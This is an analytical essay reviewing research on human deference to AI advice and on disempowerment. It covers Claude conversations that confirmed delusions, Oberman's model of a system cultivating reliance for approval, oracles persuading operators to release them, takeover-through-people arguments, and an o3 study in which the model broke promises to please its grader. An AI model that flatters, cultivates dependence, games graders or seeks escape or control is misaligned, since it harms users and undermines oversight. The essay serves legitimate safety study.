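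Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a love letter and sends it unchanged. Even if he has checked every fact in it, only he can tell whether it says what he feels. If he recognises his own feelings in it, the chatbot has only helped him put them into words. But if he sends it because it sounds better than anything he would have written, he has deferred to the chatbot about what he feels.

People who agree with an AI system may have reached the same answer by themselves, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, so many experiments record an answer before and after the advice. For numerical answers, researchers can calculate:

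weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A person might guess that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, read advice that it has 60,000, and settle on 50,000. They have moved 30,000 of the 40,000 between their guess and the advice, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.75. The weight measures how far they moved, but not whether an argument or trust alone moved them.

### Whether people correct wrong advice

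Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to separating the effect of argument from the effect of trust. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then received advice from an AI system on five of them. Some students discussed each of the five with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. Others saw only a sentence that named an answer without giving a reason. The last of the five was the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advice on it was always wrong.

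The bare sentence persuaded 17 percent of the students, and the conversation persuaded 42 percent. Students persuaded by the sentence had no argument to evaluate, so most of them were probably just deferring. The arguments in the conversation presumably account for much of the difference, although a fluent conversation may also make people more trusting.

The researchers also varied the adviser's record on the first four questions and whether students learned the right answer after each one. Among those who had conversations, the following shares adopted the wrong answer to the last question:

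| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be chance, so students without feedback did no better at resisting an adviser that had misled them four times than one that had been right every time. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students did rate the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, but when they were unsure of an answer they followed each adviser about nine times in ten. Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade them, so an ordinary error without a persuasive argument behind it might be easier to resist. But many users never get the feedback that helped some of these students. Mia Taylor, for example, will not find out whether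 a vote for Raman would have served her aims better.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment, 359 participants followed the correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and the wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

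This nearly meets the test for directing, since people followed most of the bad advice and changed their answers when the researchers changed the advice. But they were solving puzzles, and they may judge advice about their own lives more carefully. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people were much more likely to reject wrong answers when they had both incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback. Access to the chatbot made participants more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

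It was still reasonable to consult the chatbot. Participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If it is right in a share *q* of cases, and people follow it as they did in the experiments, then:

average change in accuracy = 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*)

The result is positive whenever *q* is above 0.375, so on these puzzles even a chatbot that was wrong six times in ten would have helped slightly on average. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be rational when the AI is more accurate than the person.

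The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong, so that sensible delegation could not explain the results. Participants with the model got 9 percent of the answers right, compared with 27 percent for those without it, and admitted that they did not know 3 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent. When participants with the model were paid for accuracy, they still got only 16 percent right and admitted that they did not know only 8 percent of the time. However, participants could not know at the start that this model was unusually bad, and most chatbots they had used before were probably better.

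Telling people to question the advice may not help either. In the experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected an AI system's advice in 30.5 percent of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so they would have made fewer errors if they had always followed it. More detailed advice changed how often people followed the AI, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Expertise helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong too in 66 percent of cases and the online workers in 76 percent.

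*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that was poorly justified. It also cites a study in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships and later reported following its advice. Researchers often have no correct answers to check such advice against, so they need another way to tell when following it has gone wrong.

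### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in real conversations with Claude. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that any of the following is true:

1. The person has false beliefs about reality.
2. The person makes value judgements that are not authentically their own.
3. The person acts in ways that do not fit their values.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time. The definition covers only how a person fares in a given situation. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, is the loss of human influence over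 institutions as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence.

A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, even if she never abuses that position.

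The researchers sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical help, and those in which the user had malicious intent, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential. A conversation counted as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion, or if the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude or let it make decisions across many parts of life. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

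Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that are not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions at odds with one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe form thus occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. To see what this could mean at scale, Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the measured rate of 0.076 percent, the number with severe potential for false beliefs would be:

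100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 a day

The number of people would be smaller, since one person can have several such conversations. The estimate also assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of conversations. Such potential was also more common among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

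### Scripts, masters and regret

Some users chose the person they wanted to win over, then had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, often across 50 to 100 exchanges. Claude included emojis and sometimes told them to wait three or four hours before sending. The users sent the text with little or no change, then came back to ask what to say next.

Others addressed Claude as "Master", "owner" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, including when to eat and sleep. Some told Claude it knew better than they did. This was rare, with severe cases in about one in 3,900 conversations. More users treated Claude as an expert or mentor than as an owner. The classifier also mistakenly flagged conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant, and some of the other flagged conversations involved role-play.

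The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of harm to beliefs in 0.048 percent of the sampled conversations (about 720) and to actions in 0.018 percent (about 270), but detected none for value judgements. In one group, about 50 users had sent partners, relatives or people they were courting messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

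Most users who came to believe in conspiracies against them expressed no regret. They typically brought a suspicion to Claude, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and they returned with a larger one. The users set the initial direction, but Claude's agreement helped them go further.

Anthropic concludes that users are "not being passively manipulated", since they ask for verdicts and scripts and Claude obliges. That describes how the conversations begin, but not where the content of the answers comes from. A user who asks whether to leave her husband has chosen to receive a verdict without choosing which one. If Claude tells her that he is toxic and that she must go, that verdict depends on Claude's training as well as on her account of the marriage.

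### Why users liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations in which users had rated Claude's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Training a model on these ratings alone might therefore make the problem worse.

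The researchers also tested a preference model, the kind of model developers use to score answers in reinforcement learning, on 360 invented conversations in which a user sought validation or instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each conversation, and the preference model scored them. The highest-scoring answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so the scoring did not discourage disempowering answers or encourage them much.

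The ratings could mean that people like to defer and are happy with the results, or that they do not notice the harm. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, but the researchers identified many of these cases by the regret that users expressed, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which is better evidence that people can miss the harm.

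In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation because the increase was spread over several months. Conversations about personal matters also became more common, but that cannot fully explain the increase either, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

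Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, for example, fewer people have a reason to complain about basic failures. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about basic failures. If better models eliminate those complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3 percent to 30 in 700, or 4.3 percent, even though nobody is using the chatbot differently. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

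### How far to trust the rates

The measured rates could be too high or too low. A user whom the researchers counted as delegating her love life may have rewritten every message or shown it to a friend before sending it. Another user may have sent a message, lost a friendship and never told Claude. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. They expect their figures to underestimate real harm, because people often do not recognise a distortion or do not return to report it.

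Rare events are also easy to miscount. When a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales to check Opus, Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. That is decent agreement, but if Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would contribute 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate of 0.076 percent. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule out an error rate that low. In a test, the initial screening also removed about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which pushes the measured rates down.

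All the conversations were with Claude. Other companies' models may flatter more or less, and they attract different users. Claude models also rated the conversations, so they could overlook the same problems as the models they were judging.

The hardest problem is deciding what a user's own values are. Under the study's instructions, Claude is applying a user's values if it recommends a job because they said they value stability. It is adding a value of its own if it recommends the job for the higher pay, unless the user has said that pay comes first. But most people care about pay without saying so. Under the same instructions, a student who hands in a science essay written by a chatbot counts as having no potential for acting against her values, while one who hands in an ethics essay counts as having mild potential. Both students cheated, and the second may have had no view on the topic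 for the essay to misrepresent.

People also discover some of their values by talking. A woman who starts out wanting a promotion and ends up wanting more time with her children may have found out what she cares about or absorbed Claude's opinion. The transcript could be the same in both cases. The ratings are therefore more convincing where Claude confirmed something plainly false than where the user was still making up her mind.

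### Choosing to defer

Adults have always let other people make some of their decisions. They leave their taxes to an accountant and their holidays to a spouse, and some obey a religious teacher. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is neither a sign of disempowerment nor wrong in itself. On this view, a user who decides to follow Claude has still set the direction, because following was her choice. She may also choose better that way, as the people who kept rejecting correct advice would have done if they had followed it.

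One answer is that the system can influence the user's consent. Access to a chatbot made Shaw and Nave's participants more confident even when its answers were wrong. Flattery can also make people more willing to use a chatbot again, as it did in Cheng's experiment on quarrels. If a user trusts a chatbot partly because it flattered her, her trust is weak evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy.

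This answer can invalidate too much consent, because something shapes everyone's consent. A patient may trust doctors because his parents did, and nobody concludes that he cannot agree to an operation. The objection is stronger when the party that gains from the trust also produced it, and when the person would withdraw it on learning the facts. Jones and colleagues' results suggest how often the second condition holds. Among students who did not learn the right answers, 48 percent followed an adviser that had always been wrong, compared with 21 percent of students who did learn them. More than half of that deference therefore seems to have depended on not knowing the adviser's record.

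Even a user who knowingly lets a chatbot decide has not agreed to everything in its advice. A Dutch voter who asks a chatbot to pick a party has agreed to accept its answer, but not a slant towards two parties that she is unaware of. Sharma and colleagues suggest tests that would compare the values different models express, so that users could choose an assistant knowing what it tends to favour. These tests would help someone calmly choosing between products more than someone in a crisis who already feels unable to decide anything without the chatbot.

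## A mathematical model of advice that becomes control

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026), Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, argues that the freedom to ignore any single answer from an AI system does not protect a person over a long relationship with it. People who think a system that can only talk is safe usually reason that nothing happens until someone acts on its advice, which she can, in principle, stop doing at any time. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. No single answer harms her and her goals never change, but a year later she follows every turn and could not find the way by herself.

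### Oracles that only answer questions

In AI safety research, an "oracle" is an AI system that can only answer questions, and "boxing" means cutting a system off from the outside world. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that an oracle might be safer than an AI system that could act freely, but would still be dangerous, partly because it might persuade its operators to release it.

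*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to set it free. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers, such as yes and no, that people have already judged harmless. A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length. Occasionally, at random, the software hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for the answer's accuracy. All other answers earn no reward, and people read them only after the oracle has shut down, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

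A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, so the prediction can be wrong when people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated one that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers reacted to the forecasts. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The oracle learned to predict profits accurately when nobody read its forecast, but its public forecasts remained wrong.

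Armstrong and O'Rourke also warned that a low-bandwidth oracle should be rewarded for each answer separately. If its reward depended on many questions together, it might give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led to its release. Oberman's model develops this worry, but his oracle gains influence because its user relies on it more and more, so it never has to escape.

### How reliance grows and fades

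Oberman calls the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice the influence coefficient, ε (epsilon). In each round, the person does what the system recommends with probability ε, and what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. A driver with an ε of 0.2 takes the recommended turn at one junction in five without thinking about it, and follows her own plan at the other four. Her reliance then changes from one round to the next:

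ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) · ε(t) + η · (1 − ε(t))

Here ε(t) is the driver's reliance in round *t*, and δ (delta) is the share of it that fades each round as she gets back into the habit of deciding for herself. η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance. It multiplies 1 − ε(t), the share of her behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as her reliance approaches 1. With η = 0.01 and no fading, an ε of 0.2 rises to 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.208. If 5 percent of her reliance faded each round, ε would fall to 0.198 instead.

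The value of η depends on the message. Oberman's system can *answer*, which helps the user as much as possible and builds no reliance (η = 0), or *cultivate*, which helps slightly less but builds reliance. A navigation assistant might answer by showing the whole route, or cultivate by showing only the next turn, so that the driver never learns the way.

### When cultivating reliance pays

The system's reward is the user's approval. It gets a fixed amount for the content of a plain answer and *c* less for a cultivating message, which is less useful. Every message also brings a bonus of α · ε (alpha times the user's reliance), because Oberman assumes that people who rely on a system question its answers less and rate them higher. Cultivating therefore lowers the current reward by *c* and raises the reward in each later round by α per unit of added reliance.

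Later approval counts for less, with each round of delay multiplying its value by γ (gamma). With γ = 0.95, approval in the next round is worth 95 percent as much as approval now, and approval 20 rounds away is worth 36 percent as much. The closer γ is to 1, the more the distant future affects the system's choices.

Oberman's main example uses α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0, and a user who starts with no reliance. One cultivating message in the first round raises ε by 0.01 in every later round. What it returns depends on how many rounds are left:

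15-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

16-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 0.102

The message costs 0.1, so sending it is worthwhile only in the longer session. This affects the user less than it may seem, because the best strategy in a 16-round session is to cultivate only once, which leaves ε at 0.01. A second cultivating message would have one round fewer to produce gains, and those gains would total less than its cost. The threshold also depends on the chosen numbers. If *c* were 0.11, cultivation would first be worthwhile in an 18-round session.

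Without a session limit, the discounted rounds add up to 19, so the first cultivating message returns 0.19, nearly twice its cost. Later messages have less independent behaviour left to convert, and their return shrinks to 0.19 × (1 − ε). Cultivation stops paying when this equals the cost:

0.19 × (1 − ε) = 0.1, so ε = 1 − 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.47

After *n* cultivating messages in a row, ε is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches the stopping point after 64 rounds. Oberman proves that when reliance does not fade, the best strategy is to do all the cultivating first and then only answer, because reliance built earlier is useful for longer. He compares this to companies that attract customers with low prices and charge more once it is costly to switch. If γ is below about 0.909, even the first cultivating message is not worth sending. If γ is 0.99, cultivation continues until ε is about 0.90.

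### What the user loses

In the example, the user chooses in every round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy alternative worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard task. The plain answer and the cultivating message both recommend the easy one, so a user with an ε of 0.47 loses almost half of what they would have achieved. The size of this loss depends on Oberman's assumption that the advice wins approval but is bad for the user. A system with the same rewards and excellent advice would still cultivate reliance in the same way.

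Oberman measures a person's power by their guarantee, which is how well they can do by their own plan if the system sends the worst possible messages. He proves that this guarantee never rises as ε grows, as long as the system can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Suppose a kind adviser always recommends the hard task. The user achieves as much as before, but their guarantee still drops to 1 − ε, because they would follow the advice just as readily if it turned bad. Oberman connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it.

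Someone who cares only about how people's lives go could reply that a driver with an excellent satnav has lost nothing. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment makes room for this reply:

disempowerment = harm from past steering + loss of guarantee − credit for actual help

For the kind adviser, the credit cancels the lost guarantee, so the index is zero. Whether the driver has lost anything depends on whether we judge by her results or by her protection against a change in the advice.

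### Launch checks, caps and resets

Before launch, a developer might check that users follow only a small share, ε, of the system's advice, and that no message can change their behaviour by more than that share. Oberman shows that the second part of this check cannot fail, even as ε rises. If a driver follows the advice at one junction in a hundred, no message can change more than one turn in a hundred, and if she later follows it at half of them, the limit rises to half. Oberman also proves that the starting value of ε alone cannot give a useful limit on the eventual loss, because with γ close enough to 1 the system will raise ε to any level short of 1. The theorem applies to a check made once. A developer who measured users' reliance every month could notice the rise, but Oberman does not model repeated checks.

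A cap holds ε below a fixed level however long the relationship lasts. A developer might try to enforce one by making users enter their own answer before they see the system's. Under a cap, the guarantee the user loses is at most:

cap / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95, this bound is 400 times the cap, while the user can achieve at most 1/(1 − γ) = 20. A cap of 0.01 therefore limits the loss to 4 out of 20, but a cap of 0.05 guarantees nothing, because it allows a loss of all 20. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, the actual loss is much smaller than the worst case. A cap that allows some cultivation also does not remove the incentive to cultivate.

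Nor does a cap reverse what has already happened. Suppose a system recommends every month that a tenant give up a cheap flat that she could never get back, and that a cap holds ε at 0.05. The chance that she still has the flat after 50 months is:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 percent

Regular resets return ε to its starting value. If that value is zero and the resets come at least every 15 rounds, a system with Oberman's numbers gains nothing by cultivating. But a reset would not give the tenant her flat back either, and it does not limit a system's influence within one session over someone who trusts it from the start.

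Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but a developer can wipe only the chatbot's memory, and the reliance is the user's habit. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, gives a reason to doubt that wiping the memory would end the reliance. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. With each session, they reported being slightly more inclined to take its advice, by about 0.08 standard deviations. The rise was not significantly faster with a chatbot that remembered the earlier conversations than with one that did not. However, a chatbot with months of memory might have a larger effect than one with only a few days' worth.

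Users may also be willing to follow an AI's advice from the start. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 percent of a control group that had talked about hobbies. Even when the advice had high stakes, more than 60 percent said they had followed it.

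These percentages are not values of ε, because they are self-reported and some of the advice may have been what people would have done anyway. But they make it unlikely that ε starts at zero. If a user's ε were already above 0.47, a system with Oberman's numbers would not cultivate, and a reset would leave the user following about half of its advice.

### How much depends on the approval bonus

Oberman assumes the approval bonus and does not derive it from evidence. Without it, the system never gains from cultivation, however much weight it gives to the future. In the example, a user with no reliance gives a plain answer an approval of 1, so an α of 1 means that a completely reliant user would rate the same answer twice as highly. If the bonus were half as large, the first cultivating message would return 0.095 even without a session limit, and the system would never send it.

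The best existing evidence for a bonus is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them. The users might have rated those conversations highly because they relied on Claude, or because Claude told them what they wanted to hear.

If the bonus is real, a developer could remove the incentive by not rewarding approval. The counterfactual oracle does this, since its reward comes only from answers that no user has seen. But this method works only for questions whose outcome can be checked, such as a company's profit, and not for advice about whether to leave a husband.

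The system must also be trained, or selected, for approval far in the future. A chatbot rewarded one answer at a time will not give up approval today for approval next month, even if it remembers its users for years, so the memory and long relationships that Oberman treats as raising γ are not enough. A high γ is more likely to come from a company keeping whichever version of a chatbot has the most satisfied users after six months, which would work like the outer layer of training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

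The result also depends on how fast reliance fades. With δ = 0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, the first message would return just over 0.097, less than it costs, and the best strategy would be never to cultivate. Oberman sets δ to zero during an ongoing relationship and lets reliance fade only between sessions. That assumption may fit someone who consults a chatbot all day, but not someone who asks it for advice once a month.

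### Reliance on good advice

In the driving example, reliance grows because the directions are usually right. But in the equations, the most helpful answer has an η of zero, and reliance grows only through messages that are less helpful than they could be. Oberman leaves the quality of the advice out of the rule for ε because he wants guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is. This excludes what is probably the most common reason people rely on something, which is that it usually works.

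*Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes this other mechanism. Each time an assistant gives good advice, it seems more reliable, and using one's own judgement seems less worth the effort. The user then delegates more and practises less, which makes delegating more attractive. On this account, reliance can grow even if the system has no incentive to cultivate it and sessions are short. The author puts the chance that successful delegation is self-reinforcing at about 80 percent, but the chance that this leads to serious disempowerment, rather than just a useful saving of effort, at about 40 percent.

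People have long left navigation to maps and arithmetic to calculators without much harm, but according to the post, a general assistant can take over judgement itself, and its mistakes are harder to notice. Someone with a bad map ends up in the wrong town and learns from it, but someone with a mediocre career adviser may never find out that better advice existed. In support of this, students in experiments by Jones and colleagues kept following a bad adviser unless they learned the right answers. Oberman's equation could include such learning if η became negative after a mistake that the user noticed.

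Luettgau and colleagues' findings fit both mechanisms. Experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, which could mean that use builds reliance or that people who like the advice use chatbots more. In an exploratory analysis, participants were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them more. A broader measure of sycophancy was not linked to following advice, and the researchers did not vary the flattery experimentally.

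### Users who reason and goals that change

The user in Oberman's model either obeys a message or ignores it entirely. A real driver might infer from an odd detour that there is a traffic jam ahead, and then choose a third route that she likes better. Oberman shows that someone who draws such inferences can guarantee herself at least as good a result as someone who does not, so his limits on the loss still hold. He has not proved that her guaranteed result falls steadily as ε rises.

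Experiments differ on how much the reasons given for advice influence people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could influence people's views on pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people on a railway track. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70 percent of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 27 percent when ChatGPT argued against it. The shares hardly changed when ChatGPT gave its verdict without an argument, much as Oberman's model assumes. But in the experiment on moral advice that *Tailored to you* cites, participants seldom adopted advice that came with a bad justification. Some people may accept advice that comes without a reason but reject advice that comes with a poor one.

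Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found more evidence that people pay attention to reasons. They measured the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser shared the participant's reasons and recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured. The second shared the reasons but recommended the opposite decision, and the third recommended the favoured decision but didn't share the reasons. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the second adviser most often (40 percent of the time). Someone who just wanted to be told what to do would have had little cause to choose it.

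The participants also became more cautious as the advisers' role grew. They rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38 percent when it would act for them. But the tasks were hypothetical, and the participants were choosing an adviser, not deciding whether to obey one. People can pick an adviser carefully and later stop checking what it tells them, as the driver did.

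Oberman also keeps the user's goals fixed, which leaves out the kind of influence Carroll and colleagues modelled, where a system changes what people want. If a driver came to prefer whichever destinations her assistant suggested, that change would not count as disempowerment in the model, even if she had once wanted to go elsewhere. The model also omits lost skills such as map reading, which neither a cap nor a reset would bring back.

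### Data that would test the model

No study has yet measured ε in the same people over months. Researchers could randomly assign users to an assistant that only answers questions or to an equally accurate one that also cultivates reliance. Every week, both assistants would recommend something different from what the user had already planned, in low-stakes matters such as routes or restaurants. The share of these recommendations that users followed would be a fair estimate of ε. If ε rose just as fast with the assistant that only answers questions, Oberman would be wrong to set η to zero for helpful answers. A third group with a less accurate assistant would show how much of the growth in ε depends on good advice.

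The researchers could estimate δ by taking the assistants away for a month and then repeating the test. To estimate α, they could ask everyone to rate the same set of answers at the end. If the groups that had become more reliant did not rate those answers higher, there would be no approval bonus, and the incentive to cultivate would disappear from the model.

The prediction about strategy needs a different test because it concerns the system, not the user. Researchers could train chatbots on simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, and vary only the reward's time horizon. Oberman's theorem implies that cultivation should appear only above some horizon. If reliance does not fade, cultivation should also be concentrated at the start of each relationship, so a chatbot that flattered long-standing users as much as new ones would not be following the strategy he describes.

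## From influence over users to loss of human control

Oberman's model describes one person who comes to depend on one adviser. Two other arguments describe how humanity as a whole could lose control. In a takeover through people, an AI system with aims of its own gets people to do what it cannot do by itself. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such aims, as firms, governments and citizens delegate one task after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until institutions no longer respond to what people want.

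### How the takeover argument developed

Early writing on the subject was mostly about tools. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, speculated about AI systems that help people persuade others. His examples include chatbots trained to promote an ideology and "coaches" that read a conversation and suggest what to say next. In his main scenario, people supply the aims. Political and religious movements use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their members loyal, and a few powerful ideologies crowd out the rest.

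Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and do modest damage. But in the version of his post on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he thought that a society that reasoned worse would also be worse at noticing the dangers of AI. He gave a 5 percent chance that persuasion tools matter more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

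Beth Barnes, who later founded the testing organisation METR, described three possible systems in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). A highly competent persuader would have an even chance of becoming a person's most trusted source, even after a warning that it might lie. A companion would influence its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic spouse does. An assistant would answer the questions its user could check so reliably that the user would trust it on other questions too and let it filter the news.

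Barnes estimated a 15 percent chance that the persuader would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30 percent chance each for the companion and the assistant. She called these numbers "very made-up". The timing matters because once AI systems can plan like this, persuasion is only one of several ways they might gain power. Barnes thought the threat from persuasion alone was perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard alignment failures.

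By November 2026, the most prominent warnings were about systems that pursue goals. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

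He soon added a shorter forecast. Speaking as a private citizen, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A constant risk of 10 percent a year would add up to:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent over three years

The yearly risk would have to rise for the total to reach 50 percent, which fits his remark that much of the risk is further in the future. The two forecasts also have different conditions, since only the 50 percent one assumes the fastest possible development. Both are one well-informed person's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

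Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, gave a reason to expect conflicting aims. He said that getting a system to produce answers people like is not the same as ensuring that it pursues the goals they intended (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

### A takeover through people, in premises

Put together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. Some AI systems will acquire aims that conflict with those of their users and developers.
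2. These systems will be able to act through people before they can do without them.
3. They will be persuasive or useful enough to get the help they need.
4. People will not notice and stop them in time.
5. So AI systems could take control away from people.

Christiano's forecast covers more than this argument, because his definition of a takeover does not require persuasion. The argument's conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 41 percent chance. At 50 percent for each premise, that falls to about 6 percent. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore produce very different forecasts.

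### Whether AI systems acquire aims of their own

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that has learned to do what its developers intend behaves identically to one that has learned to get high scores from the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart.

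The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task but that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

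| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later, so training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed would earn a high score. The later version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and sided with the grader anyway. In a separate experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

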